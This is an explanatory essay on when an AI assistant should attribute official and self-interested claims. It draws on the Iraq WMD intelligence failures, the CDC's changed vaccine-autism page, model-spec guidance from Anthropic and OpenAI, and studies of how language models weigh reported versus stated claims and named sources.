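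On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for action to the United Nations Security Council. He cited four human sources on the mobile factories and told the Council, "These are not assertions." The first source was Curveball, and the fourth was an Iraqi major who had defected. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator, but the warning did not reach everyone using his earlier report, which stayed in circulation. The presidential commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that virtually all the information on the mobile factories came from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator too. Inspectors found no such factories after the invasion. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

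All of the roughly 100 reports came from one witness, so an analyst who counted them as separate confirmations would have made the same mistake as the reader who counts ten newspapers as ten sources. The problem with the major's report was different. His grade had changed, but the report didn't show the new grade, so people who used it later had no way to see that it was worthless.

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger had a similar history. A foreign intelligence service sent the CIA reports about it in late 2001 and early 2002, and documents that seemed to record a sale surfaced later. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. According to the commission, the CIA eventually concluded that the original reports had drawn on the same forgeries, which meant that the documents had never independently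 confirmed the reports. The British government maintained that it had other intelligence, and Lord Butler's official review in 2004 accepted this.

Circular reporting can also pass through newspapers. On 8 September 2002, the New York Times reported that, according to American officials, Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same morning. A viewer might have counted the newspaper and the vice president as two sources, but both were passing on what the government believed. In a 2004 note to readers, the newspaper's editors wrote that officials who favoured intervention had often eagerly confirmed the accounts of Iraqi exiles. Some of those exiles had also been giving information to the government.

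The public also got a more confident text than the government did. The classified estimate said, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". In the public version, the agencies dropped "We judge that", which made a judgement read as an established fact. In its 2004 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised this change and the removal of other caveats.

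ODNI issued the first versions of Directives 203 and 206 in 2007, after these failures, so the Iraq case can't be used to test the directives. It is better evidence of what analysts need to record.

### Five checks

An assistant can't telephone a ministry or meet a source, but it can do much of what good reporters and analysts do with documents. These five checks cover most of it:

1. **Who says it?** Trace the claim to the earliest available document and name the body that issued it. For the steel company's 40%, that is the company, whichever newspaper the search returned.
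2. **How would they know?** Look for whether the source measured or saw the thing itself. John Elder had not watched the body-camera footage when he described the arrest.
3. **What do they gain?** Ask whether money, votes, a job or a legal case depends on the claim. If the claim hurts the source, that usually counts in its favour.
4. **Who else has checked?** Search for audits, court findings, outside measurements and people who disagree, and note when there are none.
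5. **Are the checks independent?** Follow each one back to its data. Count reports that lead to the same witness, press release or set of meters as one.

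## Should an AI assistant make the distinction, and when?

An assistant that repeats a self-report without attributing it sounds more certain than the evidence justifies. In the steel example, a reader who had only the company's announcement should have been 61% confident that emissions fell. An assistant that writes "emissions fell by 40%" presents this as settled. Even if the claim turns out to be true, the user is misled about how strong the evidence was.

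Someone who reads a figure on a company's website can at least see whose website it is. An assistant's answer doesn't show this. It may combine a press release, two newspaper stories and something from pretraining in one paragraph, in the same tone it uses for established facts. Links help only the users who open them, and a link to a newspaper that reprinted the press release makes the claim look better supported than it is.

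An assistant's mistakes also reach more people than a reporter's. When one reporter takes a press release at face value, readers of other papers may get a better story, but an assistant gives much the same answer to everyone who asks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, warns that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The concern applies equally to nudging them towards a ministry's views. Some users will also paste the answer into reports and web pages, and a later model may be trained on it as if it were another source.

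Companies might change their behaviour too. If assistants reported every press release as fact, companies would gain more from false ones, and in the steel example the probability that the company would announce a fall that never happened would rise from 0.60. At 0.80, the announcement would raise a reader's belief in the fall from 50% to only 54%. Honest companies would also lose, because readers would find it harder to tell their reports from false ones. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and the size of the effect is unknown.

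### Objections

Official bodies are often the best available source. A national statistics office knows more about unemployment than almost any blogger, and an assistant that treated the two alike would leave people worse informed, so it has good reason to state routine official figures plainly. But even the best source may not settle a question. The steel company owns the only meters, so nobody knows more about its emissions, yet its announcement raises a reader's confidence only to 61%.

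Attribution can also clutter an answer. If only one of ten facts rests on a company's word but all ten carry "according to", the reader can't see which one needs care. Readers who see attribution everywhere may also stop believing audited figures along with press releases. This objection seems right, and it rules out constant attribution but not selective attribution, which works as a signal because the assistant leaves it out elsewhere. Users may still prefer short, confident answers, though such answers may inform them less.

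Some of the trouble comes from the verb "claims", which can suggest that the speaker is lying. An assistant can avoid that suggestion by using "said" for everyone, as most newsrooms do.

The charge of political bias is harder to answer. An assistant that writes "the government says" about one party's ministers but states the other party's figures as fact is taking sides, even if every sentence is accurate. A developer can test for this by swapping the names. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives a similar example in which the assistant should give two identical proofs the same score, whether the student is called Mike or Maria. If two governments have the same stake in their claims, and the claims have been through the same checks, the assistant should treat them the same way.

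Applying equal standards won't produce equal amounts of attribution. An assistant will, and should, state more claims without attribution when they come from a government that lets auditors in and publishes its raw data than when they come from one that jails its statisticians. The objection is still partly right, because a model's idea of who has a good record comes from its training text, and people in some countries wrote far more of that text than people in others. If the assistant gives its reason for doubt in the answer, a user can at least dispute that reason.

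An assistant can write "the company says" without verifying the claim, because the phrase only reports where the information came from, which an assistant with search results often knows. This answers the objection that an assistant has no basis for doubting the company because it usually can't verify anything itself, such as by visiting the steelworks. That limitation matters more when the assistant describes other people's checks. If three searches turn up no audit, it should write "I found no independent audit", because it can't support the claim that "there is no independent audit".

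Attribution is also too easy, a drawback its critics mention less often. An assistant that attributed every claim would almost never write a false sentence, but it would leave the user's question unanswered. Intelligence analysts have to give a judgement as well as a source, and there's no obvious reason to ask less of an assistant.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic want Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should sound neither more nor less certain than it is. It should also never try to create a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating). If an assistant's search results described the video of George Floyd's arrest, "police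 say he died after a medical incident" would be a bad answer by that standard.

The same document condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers that avoid controversy or placate people. Attribution can be cowardly in this sense if the assistant uses "the ministry says" to avoid stating a view it has good grounds for. There is a sensible exception for questions asked within a framework everyone understands. For example, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Similarly, someone who asks what a ministry's report contains wants the contents, without a warning in every sentence.

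Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, partly because narrow training can have broad effects. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might learn that it is the sort of entity that puts protecting itself from blame first. A rule of "always attribute official claims" seems to carry the same risk.

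OpenAI's document contains more examples and less about governments. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks the assistant to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources, to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and to avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. As a rule of thumb, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should do so more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranks the possible results, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

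In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. OpenAI rejects an answer that asserts a motive, and another that says it's hard to say and all just speculation. The approved answer mentions reports of Acme's interest, offers possible reasons, and notes that neither company has officially confirmed anything. This is mostly good advice, but it could suggest that official confirmation would settle the question. A company's account of its own motives is a self-report, and the company has an obvious stake in it. Even if Acme explained its motives at a press conference, the right wording would be "Acme says it wants XYZ's engineers."

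Paraguay's population is another example of how hard it is to choose between official numbers. OpenAI approves an answer of about 6.97 million, from a website that reworks United Nations data, and rejects 6.11 million, from the 2022 national census, as probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher than the second, and no ordinary country grows that much in under three years. The two sources probably differ on how many people live there, and an assistant that noticed this would give both figures.

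OpenAI has revised the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers. The update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification about premises matters here because many users will put a self-report into their question, as in "How did the company manage to cut its emissions by 40%?" An assistant that answers by listing methods has accepted the figure without stating it.

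OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. The guidance on expressing uncertainty ranks lower, so a model can set it aside based on hints in the context. If a user seems to be in a hurry, the model might therefore omit the warning that nobody has checked a figure.

Both documents are statements by companies about their own products, so they are good evidence of what the companies intend but weaker evidence of what the models do. OpenAI calls its document partly a target and says its models don't yet fully follow it. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. OpenAI also reports that compliance has improved over time on its own tests, which is the kind of claim an assistant should attribute to the company.

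### Rules from China and the United States

China's interim measures for generative AI services have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. A draft from that April required generated content to be true and accurate. Under the final text, providers need only take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that harms the country's image. A provider can therefore let its assistant question a foreign government's figures with little legal risk, but takes a greater risk if the assistant presents evidence that contradicts a Chinese government statement. The measures don't mention attribution, but they give providers a reason to apply it unevenly.

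In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that the public uses, but a company may prefer not to train a separate model for the government.

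The passage on truth-seeking describes good behaviour well. But a government buyer decides whether a model meets that description, and the model may have to assess statements by the same government.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used to tell parents on its website that studies show no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, it rewrote the page to call that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research had yet to exclude infant vaccines as a cause of autism. The change stunned the agency's scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) called the change expected, given the views of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of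 vaccines. Kennedy told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

The CDC's vaccine page is a useful test because the CDC, a normally reliable body, changed its position without citing a new study that found a link. The page isn't quite a self-report, though, since it concerns vaccines and not the CDC's own conduct.

The evidence on the other side comes from many countries and doesn't depend on the CDC. A 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Anders Hviid and colleagues found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not. The CDC's new wording was about infant vaccines more generally, and researchers have studied some of these less than others. But a 2025 study of about 1.2 million Danish children, by a team that again included Hviid, found no increase in autism with greater aluminium exposure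 from early vaccines. CSPI's *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026), from an American consumer group, describes the science as decades strong and clear. It summarises existing research, so an assistant shouldn't count it as another study.

No set of studies can rule out every possible effect, however small. *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026) points out that anyone could adapt the CDC's sentence to an absurd claim. The likelihood ratio is also close to 1, because under a secretary who had long been suspicious of vaccines, the agency would have been about equally likely to publish the new text whether or not vaccines were harmless in this respect.

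Little has happened since to strengthen the agency's position. In June, Walker (2026), in *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized*, reported that research Kennedy had relied on was being retracted or scrutinized. In July the CDC changed its autism statement again, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, said he would support the nominee to run the agency. But Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, noted that the updated website still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. On 10 August President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines. The order doesn't directly mention autism, though Trump has publicly blamed the shots for it. A week later Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*,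 reported that Kennedy's own research project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link. The psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a group of autism scientists, told them it was the most closed project she had ever heard of, which means outsiders can't check the work.

An assistant that trusted the CDC would have reversed its answer to parents overnight. An assistant that attributed every disputed claim would now write that the CDC says one thing and many doctors say another, which makes the question look evenly balanced even though there is a great deal of evidence on one side. Anthropic's wording handles the case best because it explicitly allows for official bodies to be wrong. OpenAI's wording should lead to the same answer if the model gives more weight to "strongest scientific support" than to the CDC's reputation as a reliable source. Trump's order could support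 either answer, since a federal buyer could insist on scientific inquiry or treat the CDC's page as proof that reliable information is contradictory.

A good answer would state as fact that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. It would attribute to the CDC the claim, made since November 2025, that this conclusion is not evidence-based, and would add that neither the agency nor Kennedy's project has produced evidence of a link.

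The vaccine schedule needs different treatment because the government's decision makes it official. An assistant still has to check the date, since a schedule learned from any single month could easily be outdated. In January 2026 the CDC changed the childhood schedule to resemble Denmark's. A court later suspended the changes because Kennedy had not followed the required procedure, Techdirt reported, and the administration appealed. The American Public Health Association (APHA) is among the organisations suing. The August order then made another change.

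None of this is a reason to drop the CDC as a source. Its measles case counts come from state and local health departments, and nothing about the autism page shows that the counts are wrong. The agency has become less reliable on one subject, for reasons an assistant can name.

### When to attribute

A workable rule is to state an official claim plainly unless the source gains from being believed and no independent party has confirmed it. In that case, the assistant should name the source, say what checks it found, and give its own judgement if it has grounds for one. If independent evidence contradicts the claim, the assistant should lead with that evidence, whether or not the source gains from being believed.

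An assistant should attribute a claim to its source when the people who dispute it have evidence. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because almost any fact has somebody who denies it, and a government or a company can create a dispute by publishing a web page.

| Claim | Stake | Independent evidence | How to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state railway sets a fare of €3 | Irrelevant, since the railway decides | None needed | State it plainly |
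| A statistics office counts last month's births | Low | A published method | State it plainly and name the office |
| A steel company reports a 40% cut | High | None found | "The company says", with a note that nobody outside has confirmed it |
| The same company, after an outside audit agrees | High | Supports the claim | State it plainly and credit the audit |
| The same company, after an audit finds 12% | High | Contradicts the claim | Lead with the audit, then give the company's figure |
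| A company admits that it missed its target | Against its interest | None found | State it, with a brief "by its own account" |
| Police describe a death during an arrest | High | None yet | "Police say", with a note of what they have left out |

How much evidence an assistant needs before stating a claim plainly depends on the consequences of being right or wrong. OpenAI's ranking of answers can illustrate this with invented scores. Let a confident right answer be worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.6, a hedged wrong answer −0.4 and a confident wrong answer −2. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the confident answer scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and the hedged one 0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*). The confident answer scores higher when *p* is above 80%. The steel company's unchecked announcement, at 61%, is below that threshold, and the audited figure, at about 97%, is well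 above it.

If little depends on the answer and a confident mistake loses only 0.8 points, the threshold drops to 50%, and the assistant may as well state the company's figure. If someone is about to invest their savings and a confident mistake loses 10 points, the threshold rises to 96%, and even the audited figure barely passes. Nobody needs to compute this for each reply, but it explains why an assistant can state a claim plainly in a pub quiz and take a careful paragraph over the same claim when giving financial advice.

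### Three answers about the steel company

Suppose a user asks whether the steel company cut its emissions last year. The assistant's search returns the company's press release and ten newspaper stories based on it. A credulous assistant might write:

> Yes. The company cut its emissions by 40% last year, a major step towards its climate goals. Newspapers reported the achievement widely.

The last sentence makes things worse, because it offers ten copies of one announcement as support. An assistant that had learned blanket scepticism might write:

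> The company claims that it cut its emissions by 40%, but companies often exaggerate their environmental record, so such claims warrant caution. It is hard to say whether emissions really fell. Several independent sources may be worth consulting.

Apart from the 40%, every sentence here would fit any company in the world. The assistant doesn't mention that it looked for an audit, gives no judgement, and sends the user off to find sources that may not exist. A better answer is about as long:

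> Probably, but I found no measurement from outside the company. It says its emissions fell by 40% last year, based on its own meters. The ten news stories I found all repeat its press release. If you're thinking of investing, I'd ask whether anyone independent has checked the meters.

"Probably" matches the 61%, and the reasons for stopping there are specific to this company. If auditors with their own instruments later confirm the figure, most of the answer becomes unnecessary:

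> Yes, by 40%. Independent auditors confirmed the company's figure.

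## Do models treat a reported claim differently from a stated one?

An assistant has to recognize that a claim comes from a ministry before it can decide how far to trust the ministry. In English, the verb often shows whether the writer is also making the claim. A journalist who writes "The ministry knows that emissions fell" is also telling readers that emissions fell. If she writes "The ministry says that emissions fell", she is telling them only what the ministry said, and could add "but they didn't" without contradicting herself.

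Linguists call a context *veridical* if readers can infer from it that the claim inside it is true. "Know that" is an especially strong case because the inference survives negation: "The ministry doesn't know that emissions fell" still implies that they fell. "Say that", "claim that" and "announce that" don't imply that the claim is true or that it is false. "Confirm that" falls in between, because "The auditors confirmed that emissions fell" implies that they fell, but the grammar of "The auditors did not confirm that emissions fell" leaves open whether they did.

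An early language model picked up many of these differences but too often treated a reported claim as true. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, collected 1,498 sentences with 137 different verb constructions and wrote a negated version of each. Three people rated the claim inside each sentence from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). The researchers gave the same sentences to a version of BERT, a 2018 Google model, that labels a claim as implied, contradicted or neither. On average, BERT treated the verbs much as people did, and largely as linguistic theory predicts. But people tended to accept claims even after verbs that don't imply them, and BERT did so even more. In sentences without negation, BERT was nearly always more than 99% confident, yet its label matched the human one only 21% of the time for constructions that in theory imply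 nothing, such as "say that" and "hope to".

The human tendency is more reasonable than it looks. One sentence reported that the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, had "indicated that it is unwilling to compromise". Raters gave the GAO's unwillingness 1.7 out of 2. This seems right, since an office can more or less decide whether it is willing to compromise. "X says P" often makes P more probable without guaranteeing it. A test with only three labels can't record a partial increase, so asking a model for a probability is more informative.

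### The same sentence, learned or reported

In *Hearsay or Fact?* (October 2026), Jhang tested whether models treat a reported claim differently from a stated one. Each item has a short description of a scene, a hypothesis about it, and a new sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model gave a probability for the hypothesis without the new sentence and, in separate calls, with each version of it.

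Jhang used 240 pairs of scene and hypothesis, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence. The main measure is how far the probability moves in the expected direction, averaged over the two:

movement = ½ × [(after strengthener − before) + (before − after weakener)]

The two "before" terms cancel, so the movement is half the gap between the two later probabilities. If a model gives 80% after the strengthener and 30% after the weakener, the movement is 25 points.

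The study covers 13 models, from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 15 configurations (combinations of model and settings). Two small models that Jhang ran locally answered all 240 pairs, and the other configurations answered 120. With the "learned" wording, all 15 moved in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. With "someone said", 13 moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and Qwen3.5-4B moved slightly more with "someone said".

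The table gives results for seven configurations. A wrong-way move is one in which a strengthener lowered the probability or a weakener raised it.

| Configuration | Movement, "learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Wrong-way moves, "learned" | Wrong-way moves, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
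| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 22.5 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

These models react slightly to the word "said", moving about 5 to 25% less after a reported claim than after a stated one. Before the main runs, Jhang set 5 points as the smallest difference that would matter, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 8.9, clearly exceeded it. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same difference at low and high reasoning effort.

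The discount also differed between good and bad news, which the averages don't show. OLMo-2 discounted reports that supported the hypothesis, moving 4.7 points instead of 14.4, but did not discount reports against it. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's discount was on reports against the hypothesis. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and did not test it separately. If it holds up, two assistants with the same average discount could treat a company's good news quite differently.

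### When belief moved the wrong way

Wrong-way moves were more common after reports than after direct statements in all seven configurations in the table. One item involves two college football players in a game, and its weakening sentence is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, started at 80%. It fell to 0% when the players' age was introduced with "learned" and rose to 100% when the age was introduced with "someone said".

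The model seems to have dismissed the remark as absurd, which is sensible, but that should have left the probability at 80%. Raising it to 100% means counting the remark as evidence for the opposite, as a blanket sceptic mistakenly does. That would be right only if people were more likely to make such a remark when it's false.

In another item, the new sentence is that a child with a backpack is running away from home. Five models gave the hypothesis a probability of 0 to 5% when they "learned" this and 60 to 85% when "someone said" it. Dismissing the report seems less sensible here, because most adults would take it seriously even from a stranger. The average discount can therefore be small even when the word "said" greatly changes the estimates for a few items, because it barely changes them for many others.

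Jhang offers two explanations but tests neither. In conversation, people who add "someone said" to "it's raining" often mean that they have doubts, and models may have learned this from text. Or the models may reason about why someone would say it's raining instead of about whether it is.

Some wrong-way moves are noise. When Jhang asked the same question twice, the two local models' answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol's by about 2. Noise of that size reverses small movements more easily than large ones, so a smaller average movement would by itself produce a few more wrong-way moves. The labels are also imperfect, since people who checked the original dataset for its creators judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening ones.

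In a separate part of the study, Jhang asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates were 6 to 11% more spread out when a sentence was reported than when it was stated as fact, which is how a reader who is less sure of hearsay should respond. The two local models didn't show this pattern.

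### How large should the discount be?

Jhang does not claim that the models discount reports too much or too little. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should push a reader, and nobody has collected human probabilities for the same items and wordings. Even with human answers, the right discount for a report from "someone" would be unclear, because it depends on who is speaking.

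Suppose a reader is judging whether the steel company met its climate target. They would put the probability at 90% if they knew that emissions had fallen by 40%, and at 10% if they knew that emissions had not fallen. If they think the two cases are equally likely, they start at 50%. Learning for certain that emissions had fallen by 40% would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

The company's own announcement raises belief in the fall only to 61%. The probability that it met the target is then

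0.61 × 90% + 0.39 × 10% ≈ 59%

This is a movement of 9 points instead of 40, so the right discount is nearly 80%. If independent auditors confirm the announcement, belief in the fall is about 97%, the probability of a met target is about 88%, and the right discount is about 5%. The discounts of 5 to 25% in Jhang's table would suit a fairly reliable source, which a passer-by describing a street scene may well be. They would be far too small for the steel company's unchecked announcement.

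### Acknowledging a belief and doubting an institution

KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) tests a related skill. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Machine Intelligence, November 2025), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, a user says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true.

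Many models failed to identify what a user believed when the belief was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025). In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks ChatGPT what fraction they believe is in use. ChatGPT responds by explaining that the idea is a myth.

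The models did much better with other people's beliefs, as in "Mary believes that…", than with beliefs that began with "I". Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that models released from May 2024 onwards scored 95% on other people's false beliefs and 62.6% on false beliefs that began with "I".

Developers have since replaced all the leading models in the study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash, and the leaderboard for Suzgun and colleagues' *Belief in the Machine* covers the same 24 models. Newer models have improved on other tests of belief. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 almost perfectly predicted where a character with a false belief would think an object was, while GPT-4o was erratic. On a harder test, which counts a model as right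 only if it answers every variant of a question correctly, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 12.3 for the best model of 2023 and 87.5 for humans, according to *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*. But both tests are about characters in stories, so they don't show whether newer models still have trouble with "I believe".

Even a perfect score on that KaBLE task would not show that a model handles official claims well. The question already contains the answer, and the model only has to repeat it without being distracted by the facts. Judging an official claim requires the model to decide how much the claim should change its estimate of what is true. A model can also recognise most of the false statements in KaBLE because they are familiar, like the myth about the brain. When a ministry makes a new claim, the model usually has nothing in memory to compare it with.

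An assistant needs to be able to report what a source claims and to judge whether the claim is true. If a user asks what the ministry says about its housing target, the assistant should answer that the ministry says it met the target, even if an audit found otherwise. A model that can't separate the two questions might correct the ministry without reporting its position. The results for "Mary believes" suggest that this is now a fairly small problem, since "the ministry says" is also in the third person. It is harder for a model to answer whether the ministry really met its target.

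### Hearsay in Turkish verb endings

English writers can leave out "reportedly", but Turkish speakers who describe a past event usually have to choose between two verb endings. The ending *-DI* traditionally suggests that the speaker saw the event or firmly vouches for it, while *-mIş* suggests that the speaker heard about it or inferred it. For example, "emisyonlar düştü" means "emissions fell", and "emisyonlar düşmüş" means "emissions apparently (or reportedly) fell".

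Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether the choice also depends on how trustworthy the source is. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". In both cases, the speaker has the information second-hand. Among answers that used one of the two endings, 68% had the firmer *-DI* when the source was trusted, and 52% when it was less trusted.

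Ten language models completed 200 such sentences under three sets of instructions, and only one, Gemma 3 27B, came close to the human pattern. When asked for a past-tense verb, it used *-DI* in 98% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 85% for the others. Most models showed no reliable difference, and one, Orbita, showed a significant difference in the wrong direction under one set of instructions. When the researchers offered only two options, several models differed in the expected direction, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for testing many models. Most models picked the expected ending little more often than chance.

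All ten were small or openly available models, and some often failed to produce a usable verb, so the results are weak evidence about the best current assistants. The test also measures grammar rather than belief, since a model could discount the neighbour's report and still choose *-DI* out of habit. But the ending is what matters to a reader, so an assistant that answers in Turkish with "düştü" has vouched for the steel company's figure, whatever probability it would give if asked.

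### From "someone" to the ministry

Most of these experiments use generic speakers, such as "someone" in Jhang's and "I", James and Mary in KaBLE. None of them has a track record or a budget that depends on being believed. The Turkish study does include official sources, such as the Official Gazette and a hospital notice board, but uses them as examples of sources to trust. That is reasonable for a notice about the water supply, because a municipality generally knows whether it has turned off the water and gains little by lying. The study doesn't test whether people or models become more careful when a municipality praises its own water service.

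There is evidence that current models detect reporting language and usually give reported claims slightly less weight, but not that they discount official self-reports by a suitable amount. Attributing a claim to "the company" instead of "someone" could lead a model to give it more weight because the company is a known institution, or less because the company has a stake in the claim.

Jhang's method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could attribute the same sentence to the steel company, its auditors and a rival firm, then have the company make a similar claim about someone else's emissions. If the model discounted all these claims equally, it would be reacting only to the word "said". If it discounted the company's claim about itself the most, it would be using something closer to source discernment.

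## Do models favour governments and well-known sources?

Jhang's anonymous "someone" had no reputation that could influence a model. When a claim does have a named source, models tend to favour a government office over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private person. But a particular newspaper's track record has little effect on how far they change an answer.

### Two records for Sarah Kim

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a model's choice between two conflicting documents depends on who issued them. They used invented people, buildings, companies and products so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each had a short table of facts, and the researchers made further versions with one fact changed. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other as 14 August 1987. They made 7,440 conflicting pairs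 from 373 of these entities.

They invented the sources too, so the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned about real ones. A table could come from a government office such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a made-up local newspaper, a named private person, or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each of the two answers instead of having it write a reply.

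Their measure is the change that the source labels make:

preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 75% when the 1986 table is attributed to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user. The preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. Many models also favour either the first or the second table they see, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. If the registry's table comes second and adding the sources raises the probability of 1986 from 40% to 56%, the preference in that order is 16 points, and the average of the two orders is 18.

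All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Each model also ranked the four types of source consistently, never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The combined ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users, and it stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or relabelled the answers. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

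All the models also tended to side with the more popular source when the researchers added circulation figures to the newspapers and follower counts to the social media accounts. The effect disappeared when they presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models weren't just reacting to big numbers. A private person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

When neither table has a source, nobody could tell which date is right. Yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 3%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59%, and that fell to 46% once the tables had sources. Some fall is reasonable, since a source is a reason to favour one date. The very low probabilities are harder to defend, because without sources the models had no reason to favour either date.

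### The same table twice

Models stopped favouring the government source when a weaker source's table appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The accompanying table shows how much each presentation shifted the models' preference, on average, compared with the same pairing without the extra support.

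| Rival claim from social media | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media version. In the third, they stayed with the government's version. This is close to the reverse of good practice, because a second user might have found out the date independently, whereas a second copy adds no evidence. The models seem to respond to how often the text appears, since they moved 30 points for the extra copy and only 6 for the extra user.

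Repetition worked against the government here, but it may more often help the government in real search results full of reprinted press releases. A ministry's claim would then benefit from both the ministry's name and the repetition.

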